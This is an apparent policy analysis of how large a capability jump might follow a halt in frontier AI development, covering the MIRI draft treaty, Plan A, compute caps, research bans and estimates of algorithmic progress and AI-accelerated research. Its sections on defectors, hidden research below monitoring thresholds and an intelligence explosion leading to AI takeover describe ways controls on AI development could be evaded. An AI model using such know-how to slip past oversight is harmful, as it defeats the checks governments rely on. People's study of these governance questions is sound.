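OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September would be little evidence of what a halt of years would do, even if it were perfectly documented. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it would improve by about 3% in eleven days. That gain would be too small to distinguish from the effects of other differences between models, such as size, data and later training.

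The effects that would make the jump small after a long halt take time to appear. In the Whitfill model, algorithmic progress takes months to adjust to a change in the growth of compute. Chips ordered before a short pause still arrive, and researchers can work through ideas that earlier large runs helped them choose. Few investors or students will give up on AI because of a six-week delay to one company's run. The AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risks very small requires many years of slowdown. Over that long a period, investment could dry up and researchers could run out of ideas that they can test on small models. But AI agents would also have years to add to the stored methods, so a long halt could also strengthen the case for a large jump.

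Each company also paused while its competitors carried on. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that pauses alone has a strong reason to continue its research so it can catch up quickly. If a halt stopped all the leading developers for years, none would lose ground to the others, and they might cut their research budgets or spend the time preparing for the halt to end.

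## The case that the terms of the halt decide the size

Investors and AI developers would adapt to whatever rules a halt imposed, so the size of the jump is partly a policy choice. The jump, J, equals E × H, where E is the stored efficiency gain and H is the growth in physical compute. Governments can limit E by restricting research on algorithms, and H by limiting the chips available for a large run. They can also make companies publish their research, which changes who has the stored methods, and raise the cap on training runs in steps when the halt ends. Two detailed plans combine these measures differently. One bans most of the research and allows only small runs, while the other lets runs grow and tries to slow the research.

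### Banning research as well as large runs

The stricter plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which would rule out a repeat of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and smaller runs would need no permission. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

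Scher and colleagues base much of their case for restricting research on an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. After three years at that rate, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would match a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP using the methods available when the treaty began, more compute than GPT-4 took. After a little over four years, a run of 10^22 FLOP, small enough to need no permission, would achieve what 10^24 FLOP did at the start. To keep capabilities from rising, the coalition would have to keep lowering its thresholds and inspecting smaller groups of chips. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

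A steady decline in the compute needed would give the coalition at least some warning, but a sudden advance might not. The treaty's drafters cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An approach other than deep learning might need so little compute that the cap would hardly matter. The drafters concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to keep a cap on training effective for decades.

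The research ban is meant to protect the cap, but it would also shrink the jump after the halt. Suppose it cut research effort to 10% of its earlier level, the upper end of the estimate in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. If progress fell in proportion to effort, a three-year halt would store a gain of about 1.4-fold instead of 27-fold. The remaining researchers would probably achieve more than a proportional share, because they could pick the most promising ideas. If progress fell only with the square root of effort, the stored gain would be about 2.8-fold.

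Modelling by the AI Futures Project also suggests that a halt achieves little if research continues. Lifland reports that, in the group's model, delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while research continues puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

### Could anyone enforce a research ban?

Scher and colleagues think a ban on algorithmic research could be enforced, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence services. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only methods from an approved list, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of banned research.

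That check catches a method only when someone uses it in a run large enough to monitor. A team that ran only small experiments could build up ideas and wait, and much of the research in Barnett's catalogue of innovations would fit into experiments below the 10^22 threshold. The ban would therefore probably slow research better than it would reveal how much had accumulated in secret.

AI research agents make enforcement even harder, because inspectors can no longer estimate how much research is going on by counting skilled people. In 2025, the treaty's drafters warned that once AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would need to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, and that this would take more invasive measures. Agents need chips and leave records, so inspectors in monitored data centres could look for research in the logs, but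 small private clusters would be much harder to search.

Researchers would lose their field, the United States would give up its technological lead, and chip owners and investors would lose money. Everyone would also forgo the benefits of more capable AI.

The treaty would do less to restrain H, the growth in compute available for the largest run. The coalition would track new chips, but factories could keep making them and companies could keep using them to run existing models. If that compute tripled every year, as in the earlier example, and the treaty collapsed after three years, H would be 27, and even a stored gain of 1.4 would bring the jump to about 38. Scher and colleagues recognise that a country could break out of the treaty quickly with chips it already had. If the coalition decommissioned the chips and their supply chain, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would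 lose the AI services they already use.

### Plan A: bigger runs, slower algorithms

The other plan, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, appeared in July 2026. It is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The team calls the policy "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to the *Executive summary*, the world first pauses all new training runs, then resumes them under joint rules after long negotiations.

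From then on, developers keep training larger models while governments slow the algorithms. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the plan takes the largest runs from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035, more than a fourfold increase every year. The main reason to prefer compute to better algorithms is safety. A developer with plenty of compute can use a very large model that reasons in readable text, whereas a more efficient algorithm might produce a smaller model whose reasoning nobody can read.

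Because the largest run keeps growing, unused training compute has less time to build up than under a fixed cap. Each new model is a limited step from the last as long as the deal holds. The danger is that the deal collapses. The AI Futures Project acknowledges in *How to pace the US frontier* that an international agreement may leave a lot of compute in uses other than AI development, which "could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves."

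Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quantifies this danger. In its scenario, the world's total AI compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, about five times faster. An explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster in 2033, after two tenfold increases (5 × 5), and roughly 600 times faster in 2040, after four. One that would have taken a year could then take two weeks in 2033, or as little as a day in 2040.

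These multiples describe how fast progress would run after a collapse, so they are not estimates of J, which compares two training runs. The figure of 600 is also hard to believe. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that more compute won't speed up an experiment that takes a week to give a result. Researchers would have to get around nearly every such delay to fit a year's progress into a day. But even a much smaller speed-up would leave little time to react, and a defector could also start using algorithms that the regulators had banned.

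### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

The AI Futures Project proposes enforcing a deal between the United States and China through mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would put nearly all its data centres where the other could destroy them, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep working. If either country caught the other breaking the deal, it could stop the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

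If this worked, it would cut H just as the deal ended. It would reduce E much less, because a defector could copy its algorithms and trained models elsewhere before losing the chips. The threat also depends on inspectors noticing a violation and the rival acting on it, all within days.

Forethought worries most that the rival would decide not to act against the defector. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here protect the defector, since a rival that destroyed the defector's data centres could expect to lose its own. By 2040 the rival would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the defector from quickly rebuilding, which would mean wrecking most of the physical economy.

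China would have another reason to hesitate, because carrying out the threat would leave it much further behind. Under Plan A, it would have more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but both countries would keep older chips in storage, and the American store would be ten times the size of the Chinese one. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises the possibility of letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. That would make retaliation more certain, but it would also make a false alarm catastrophic.

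Forethought tentatively prefers to ban new chips and chip factories instead, and let capabilities grow slowly through software. A collapse would then release much less compute. But governments would give up the safety advantages of large, readable models, and secret projects can steal software more easily than hardware. The choice is close, and Forethought doesn't claim to know which route is safer.

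### Moving compute to other uses

Governments can reduce the compute that goes into AI development without waiting for a treaty or banning chips. The reallocation plan that Larsen and Dean published in November 2026 would limit capabilities research to 15% of each company's compute from January 2027. Each company would log all its computing jobs, classify them and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. Larsen and Dean estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to adopt Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

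This measure costs companies less than a ban, because they can earn money from customers with the chips they move. In a conditional version from the think tank IFP, incentives to move resources away from automated AI research apply only if that research passes a risk threshold.

The difficult part is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean include any job that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but admit there are many edge cases. They expect that reversing the cap would cause a spike in progress, and the reversal could also be very quick. In their example disclosure, capabilities research takes 64% of the company's compute before the cap. Going back from 15% to 64% would more than quadruple the compute for research and training without the company buying any chips.

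### Publishing the research

Plan A would regulate algorithms mainly by making them public. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that everyone could see anything that one AI researcher could see, such as training code or an architecture design. Anyone could also run any experiment that an AI researcher could run. Data centres that only serve customers would stay private, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

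Publication weakens the incentive behind the case for a large jump, because a company that can't keep its discoveries secret gains little by saving them for the end of a halt. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about computing budgets, that a company doing capabilities research in public would pay the full cost and share the benefits with all its competitors. Publication would also let regulators estimate E much more accurately, because they could examine and test the accumulated methods before deciding how large the first run should be.

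But publication could make the jump larger if enough research continued, because each company could start its first run with every company's discoveries, rather than only its own and whatever it had managed to copy. If the halt collapsed, many projects would then have the same powerful methods. The leading American companies would also lose their advantage in algorithms, which is one reason the AI Futures Project would require publication of all research only under an international deal, and would limit a purely American rule to safety research. Auditors would still have to check that companies weren't holding back their best ideas.

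### What if the best methods need scale?

Both plans depend on how algorithms improve, and Forethought argues that the history of language models supports limiting training runs rather than research. Many of the most important improvements were scale-dependent, so they saved far more compute in large runs than in small ones. The threefold yearly gain in the MIRI draft comes from a period when runs were growing quickly. If much of that gain came from the growth itself, algorithms would improve more slowly under a hard cap, so the cap would stay effective for longer and governments would have less need to ban research. A new approach that needed very little compute would still be a threat.

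The same reasoning counts against Plan A's approach of slowing research while training runs grow. Larger runs make good methods easier to spot. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had invented the Transformer. By 2026, even a badly built one might be 100 times more efficient than the older design, and researchers could hardly miss it. Larger runs would also make new kinds of improvement worth finding.

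This is a serious problem for any attempt to keep researchers from finding better algorithms, but Plan A also relies on regulators to ban the use of dangerous ones. Those bans could hold even if researchers kept finding them. Known but forbidden methods would then accumulate, and the reward for breaking the deal would grow.

Because of scale dependence, methods that look minor under a run-size cap can help much more in the first large run afterwards, as in Davidson's mixture-of-experts example. So a cap could also end in a big jump, even if it appeared to have nearly stopped algorithmic progress. Forethought's evidence for scale dependence is strongest for pretraining. It thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale as well, but has no conclusive measurements.

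### Raising the cap in steps

Governments can also split the jump into smaller steps by limiting the compute used in the first training runs after the halt. If algorithmic research during the halt has produced a 27-fold gain, the first new run must use less compute than the last run before the halt to avoid a 27-fold step. The table shows an example schedule in which permitted compute triples every six months while algorithms keep improving threefold a year.

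| Time since resumption | Physical compute (last old run = 1) | Efficiency gain since the halt began | Effective compute (last old run = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/9 | 27 | 3 |
| 6 months | 1/3 | 47 | 16 |
| 12 months | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The first step is threefold, but the next two are each about fivefold because researchers have found more improvements in the meantime. To keep every step at threefold, regulators would have to raise the compute limit by only about 1.7-fold each time. They would need a good estimate of algorithmic progress, which is another reason to make companies disclose their methods. Scale-dependent methods could still make the later steps larger than planned.

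A gradual schedule would require companies to train for more than a year with less compute than they used before the halt, even though they would have better methods and probably more chips. They would lobby hard against it. Scher and colleagues would end their treaty only after alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems, and might then allow a single, globally monitored project. A coalition with that much control could choose a slow schedule, but regulators in a weaker agreement might not be able to resist the companies' lobbying.

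Restarting in steps can't limit the jump if the halt ends in an emergency, and a halt by one country makes such an ending more likely. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States stopped alone. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year, and expects that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. American companies would then have a strong reason to put all their chips and all the methods developed during the halt into the first training run.

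## How fast algorithms improve when training runs cannot grow

Most of the calculations so far assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. That figure comes from a period when training runs were also growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that they grew about fourfold a year for notable models. A halt would end that growth, so the stored gain depends on how fast researchers can improve methods for runs of a fixed size. Nobody has published a direct measurement of that rate at frontier scale. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year, mostly because they measure different things.

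### Where the threefold figure comes from

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how much less compute the newer ones needed to reach the same loss. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trained on:

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

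L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text. L₀ is a floor that no model can get below, and the other letters are constants. To include algorithmic progress, they assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra text, and that both extras grow steadily with the calendar:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

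Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. A 2022 model then behaves as if it were larger than a 2015 model with the same N and D. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so better methods make effective compute grow at rate a + b and double every ln 2/(a + b) years.

The best estimate was a doubling every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain per year, which people usually round to three, with an interval from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Even if the method were perfect, three years of progress could bring a gain of 6-fold to about 250-fold.

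The method also has a weakness that matters a lot for a halt. Its formula attributes progress to time, but compute was rising over the same years. If a new technique helps only in large runs, its benefit appears when runs get larger, and the formula counts this as steady improvement over time. Ho and colleagues tested versions in which the exponents α and β changed over the years, which is one way scale-dependent progress could appear. These versions predicted held-out results almost as well as the main one, so the data can't clearly distinguish scale-dependent progress from steady improvement over time.

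Extrapolating the team's rate gives a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but the team never observed even a 10,000-fold gain in its dataset and warned that recent methods might do little for small models. Parker Whitfill, whose compute model underlies much of the case for a small jump, has separately argued that the sample is biased because compute and measured efficiency rise together. Correcting for that could cut the total gain about tenfold and lower the yearly gain to a little over twofold.

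### Broader measures and catch-up

Ho and colleagues looked only at pretraining. A later paper led by Ho, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), combined many benchmarks into a single capability scale and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Benchmark scores also reflect what developers do after pretraining, which probably explains much of the difference between the two estimates. One estimate cited in *On the Origin* equates the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with a tenfold gain in pretraining compute. Spread over two years, a single gain of that size multiplies each year's improvement by about three, and it may not happen again.

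The highest figures come from MIRI's governance researchers. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models released from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of capability fell. For each level, the author fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was about 60-fold. The author forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

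These figures describe catch-up, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a capability that someone else has already reached. Suppose a leading company gets a certain score with 10^25 FLOP, and a year later a follower matches it with 5 × 10^23. The follower's recipe needs one-twentieth of the compute for that score, but the leader couldn't necessarily use it at 10^25 FLOP to get a model as good as one trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP using the old methods. The follower may have trained on text written by the leader's model, in which case its FLOP count leaves out a large part of the compute behind the result. Newer models are also more likely to have had reasoning training or to have seen questions like those in the benchmark.

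The size of the jump depends on frontier progress, which means surpassing the best existing model with a training run of the same size. Catch-up matters more for whether a compute cap keeps working during the halt, because it determines how soon a small permitted run could match an older large one. Using the 16-fold or 60-fold figure to estimate the jump would therefore be a mistake.

### How much of the gain came from larger runs

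*On the Origin*, a paper from MIT, looks for the individual improvements that add up to the historical trend. It reports ablations, experiments that replaced modern components of small Transformers with older ones and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same loss. Most modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the choice between common learning-rate schedules (rules for how strongly a model adjusts itself as training goes on) made almost no difference.

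The gains also overlapped. Multiplying all the separate results, including the switch to the Transformer itself, would give a 21.7-fold improvement over the older design, but making all the changes at once gave only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for untested improvements, such as better data, still left the total below 100-fold at small scale, far short of 22,000-fold.

The team then looked for improvements that grow with scale. The older design was the LSTM, a network that reads text one piece at a time and was standard before the Transformer. They trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, none above 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results from each:

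L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the estimated floor and C is training compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two curves equal shows that the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

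The measured advantage was about 8-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to 2017 compute levels gives about 77-fold. A Transformer without its later refinements had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so those refinements help by roughly the same factor at every size.

The other scale-dependent improvement was a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found in their Chinchilla work that model size and the amount of training text should grow together. The two rules give similar results at about 10^20 FLOP, but Forethought estimates that the newer rule cuts the compute needed at frontier scale by roughly tenfold or more. The gain in practice is less certain because it's unclear how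 many developers had followed the 2020 rule.

Forethought reports that the paper projects a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 if compute grows as it actually did, but only a 155-fold gain if every run stays at 10^18 FLOP. Holding compute fixed lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13, which lowers the annual gain from 3.3-fold to 1.9-fold. The paper's current text gives a smaller total gain for growing compute, 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

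All these totals rest on a long extrapolation from very small models. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter larger or smaller, the 3,360 could be anything from 485 to about 36,000. I would trust the direction of the result much more than its size, except that most of the 155-fold figure still comes from the Transformer.

Every frontier model already uses the Transformer, so developers could not gain from adopting it during a halt that began now. The MIT team illustrates the problem with an example series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. The series involves no new inventions after the first model, so the 63% growth comes entirely from larger runs and would stop as soon as a halt began.

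The constant factor of two is doubtful. Forethought cites two other studies that estimate the gain from mixture of experts at 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ in size, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. If they are right, even more of the historical trend came from larger runs.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson accepts that scale dependence inflates the measured rate, but thinks the effect is small in the figures AI companies use. Comparing today's models with a design from many years ago inflates the rate a lot, because compute has grown greatly since then. Davidson guesses that companies instead compare each new model with their own methods from a few months or a year earlier, when training runs were only slightly smaller.

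Davidson gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Using the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, it calculates that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 gives a yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 3.3 times.

To remove the effect of the larger run, the company would train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this model. The gain at fixed compute is then a factor of 2.5, so the usual calculation overstated it by about a third.

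That error is modest for one year, but it compounds over a longer halt. Over three years, 3.3-fold a year gives 37-fold and 2.5-fold gives about 16-fold, so the correction more than halves the gain built up during the halt. Small errors in the rate affect the size of a jump more than they affect Davidson's question, which was whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. The main concern there is whether progress speeds up or slows down.

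The correction also covers only methods that researchers have already found. If larger runs make new kinds of improvement worth finding, as Forethought argues, a halt would leave researchers to use up the existing kinds. Progress might stay fast for a year or two while researchers explored what works at the scale they had just reached, and then slow down. Davidson's comparison of one year with the next can't show how soon the slowdown would come.

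### Tests at a fixed scale

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by keeping compute fixed from the start. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public text dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. With 10^19 FLOP, better data produced a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain.

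If those two factors multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is almost the same as Forethought's figure for 10^18 FLOP, and it's more useful for a halt because all the progress came after the Transformer. It could still be too high for frontier models, because the ablations showed that separate gains can overlap, and Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped small runs but stopped helping at larger scales. It could also be too low, because Patel and Han could test only public methods, and the leading companies keep their best ones secret.

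The NanoGPT speedrun gives a much faster rate. This public contest is to train a model of 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The record fell from 45 minutes in mid-2024 to under three minutes in early 2025, a speedup of more than 15-fold in under a year.

Much of that speed came from improving a training recipe that nobody had tuned for the contest. Faster code and lower-precision arithmetic also cut the time without reducing the number of operations, so the falling times overstate progress in algorithmic efficiency. Still, people keep finding new ideas at a fixed scale. Muon, a new method for updating a model's parameters during training, produced the third record, and a new form of attention (the part of a Transformer that relates words to one another) appeared only at the 58th.

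In an April 2026 research note, METR sorted contributions to the speedrun by whether humans or AI agents made them. The speedrun's public history is hard to interpret because it contains only successes, so it doesn't show how many failed attempts each record took or whether that number is rising. A method that sets a record at 124 million parameters also may not help a frontier model, which is thousands of times larger.

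### The loss curves published in 2026

Outsiders had almost no data on pretraining progress inside the leading companies until November 2026, when Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's pretrained models. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models.

Cotra and Denain found the sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to these losses, which cover 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

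This doesn't mean algorithms began to improve seven times as fast, because larger runs also lower the loss and OpenAI didn't publish the compute behind each model. The earlier period was also unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs no sudden change in the pace of research. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the methods it had accumulated and used much more compute, all within about six months.

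If gw is right, the steep line reflects both old discoveries and larger runs, and the average over the whole period is a better guide to the pace of research. Loss fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 0.76 for one of the 2026 models, or between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, which is about twice the earlier rate. That explanation would also make OpenAI's recent history a small example of methods accumulating before a large run used them, although no ban was in place.

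The measurements are also in doubt. OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published losses may not be adjusted for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that but thinks it's possible, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

The test set consists of OpenAI's own code, and Ord has also pointed out that newer models train more heavily on code. Ivanov tested this concern on open-weight models by measuring their losses on code, web text and a mixture of other material. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, which weakens the objection, although OpenAI's models could differ.

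Broad capability scores show no matching break in 2026, which is harder to explain. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use long outputs, such as extended reasoning, a difference that pretraining loss doesn't capture. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR offers this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Whatever the explanation, a sharp fall in loss may not bring an equally sharp rise in what a model can do.

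Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December, also falls over time. Kaplan's point that most 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train is more relevant to a halt. Some of those models advanced the frontier, yet their training runs were less than five times as large as GPT-4's. If training runs had grown fourfold a year since 2023, they would have been 64 times as large as GPT-4's.

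The comparison is rough because it involves two companies, but it suggests that frontier models can improve a great deal while training runs grow slowly. Kaplan adds that outsiders have usually overestimated the compute behind Claude models. Calculations based on those estimates would have understated how efficient Anthropic's methods were. But Anthropic's compute for experiments may have kept growing throughout, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if that growth stopped too.

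### A range for a halt

The table converts the main estimates into yearly gains.

| Estimate | What it measures | Were runs growing? | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | Yes | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| *On the Origin*, current text | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | Yes | 2.1 |
| Forethought's figure from the same paper | Pretraining at 10^18 FLOP, 2017–2025 | No | 1.9 |
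| Patel and Han | Benchmarks after pretraining at 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | No | 1.9, if the gains multiply |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmarks, all stages of training | Yes | About 6 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | Cheapest way to match an existing capability | Yes | 16 to 60 |

During a halt, algorithms could plausibly improve about 1.5-fold to 4-fold a year, with a best guess between 2 and 2.5. The two fixed-compute estimates are just below that best guess, and Davidson's correction reduces the usual threefold figure to about 2.3. Applying the same correction to the sixfold benchmark estimate gives just under four, which sets the top of the range. Davidson invented the numbers behind the correction, so it is only a rough guide. The bottom of the range allows for improvements that overlap and for small-scale gains that shrink in large runs.

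This range assumes that researchers keep enough chips for their experiments, and it excludes any speedup from AI research agents. It is also an average, so the rate could start near the top and finish near the bottom if researchers use up the methods that work at the permitted scale.

AI companies could narrow the range considerably by publishing the comparison Davidson describes, in which they train a model with this year's methods and last year's compute. They wouldn't need a full frontier run, because a series of smaller runs with each year's recipe would show whether the gap between recipes widens as compute grows. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) makes an even simpler request, for OpenAI's loss graph plotted against training FLOP instead of dates. That would separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods in the 2026 acceleration.

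The companies probably have most of this data already, because they need scaling curves to plan their own runs. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hesitated before publishing even its losses, because they show competitors more clearly where the company stands. Competitors could learn more from losses plotted against compute, including how efficient OpenAI's methods are.

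## How much AI research agents speed up progress during a halt

The estimate that algorithms would improve 1.5-fold to 4-fold a year during a halt leaves out AI research agents. How much they would add depends on the acceleration factor. The best evidence for that factor comes from Anthropic in 2026, when the company was still training new frontier models and could add chips.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

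METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report.

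METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same score that Kaplan compared with pretraining loss. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

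Outsiders would have struggled to detect this acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at a model called Mythos and no other change of pace. The scores of unreleased models rule out that explanation.

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, though it thinks other factors probably helped in late 2025. Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80% figure, METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks. This information would be the most useful for predicting the effects of a halt, and without it readers have to trust METR's judgement on how much AI speeds up progress.

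There are also two smaller reasons for caution. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Neither issue suggests whether the estimate is too high or too low.

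Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

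The twofold pace is for people and agents working together. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

### From faster models to faster research

The AI Futures Project combined METR's two guesses to estimate that AI makes Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Simple arithmetic gives about the same answer. If AI supplies 80% of the extra pace, the result is 1.8. If it supplies 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, the result is 2^0.8, or 1.74. The result depends far more on where the overall speed-up falls in METR's range than on the formula. On the logarithmic scale, an overall speed-up of 1.3 gives 1.2, and a speed-up of 3 gives 2.4.

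Few forecasters expected this. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a 1.7-fold effect by November 2026 was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's own model. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected an effect between 1.15-fold and 1.3-fold for the year.

The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 measures the speedup in overall progress, which comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how to convert such a figure into an acceleration factor for algorithms alone. If overall progress becomes twice as fast while training compute grows at its old rate, better algorithms must supply all of the extra progress. Algorithms would have to improve 3 times as fast if they supply half of ordinary progress, or 2.5 times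 as fast if they supply two-thirds, so Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3. The same calculation converts 1.7 into a factor of about 2.1 to 2.4.

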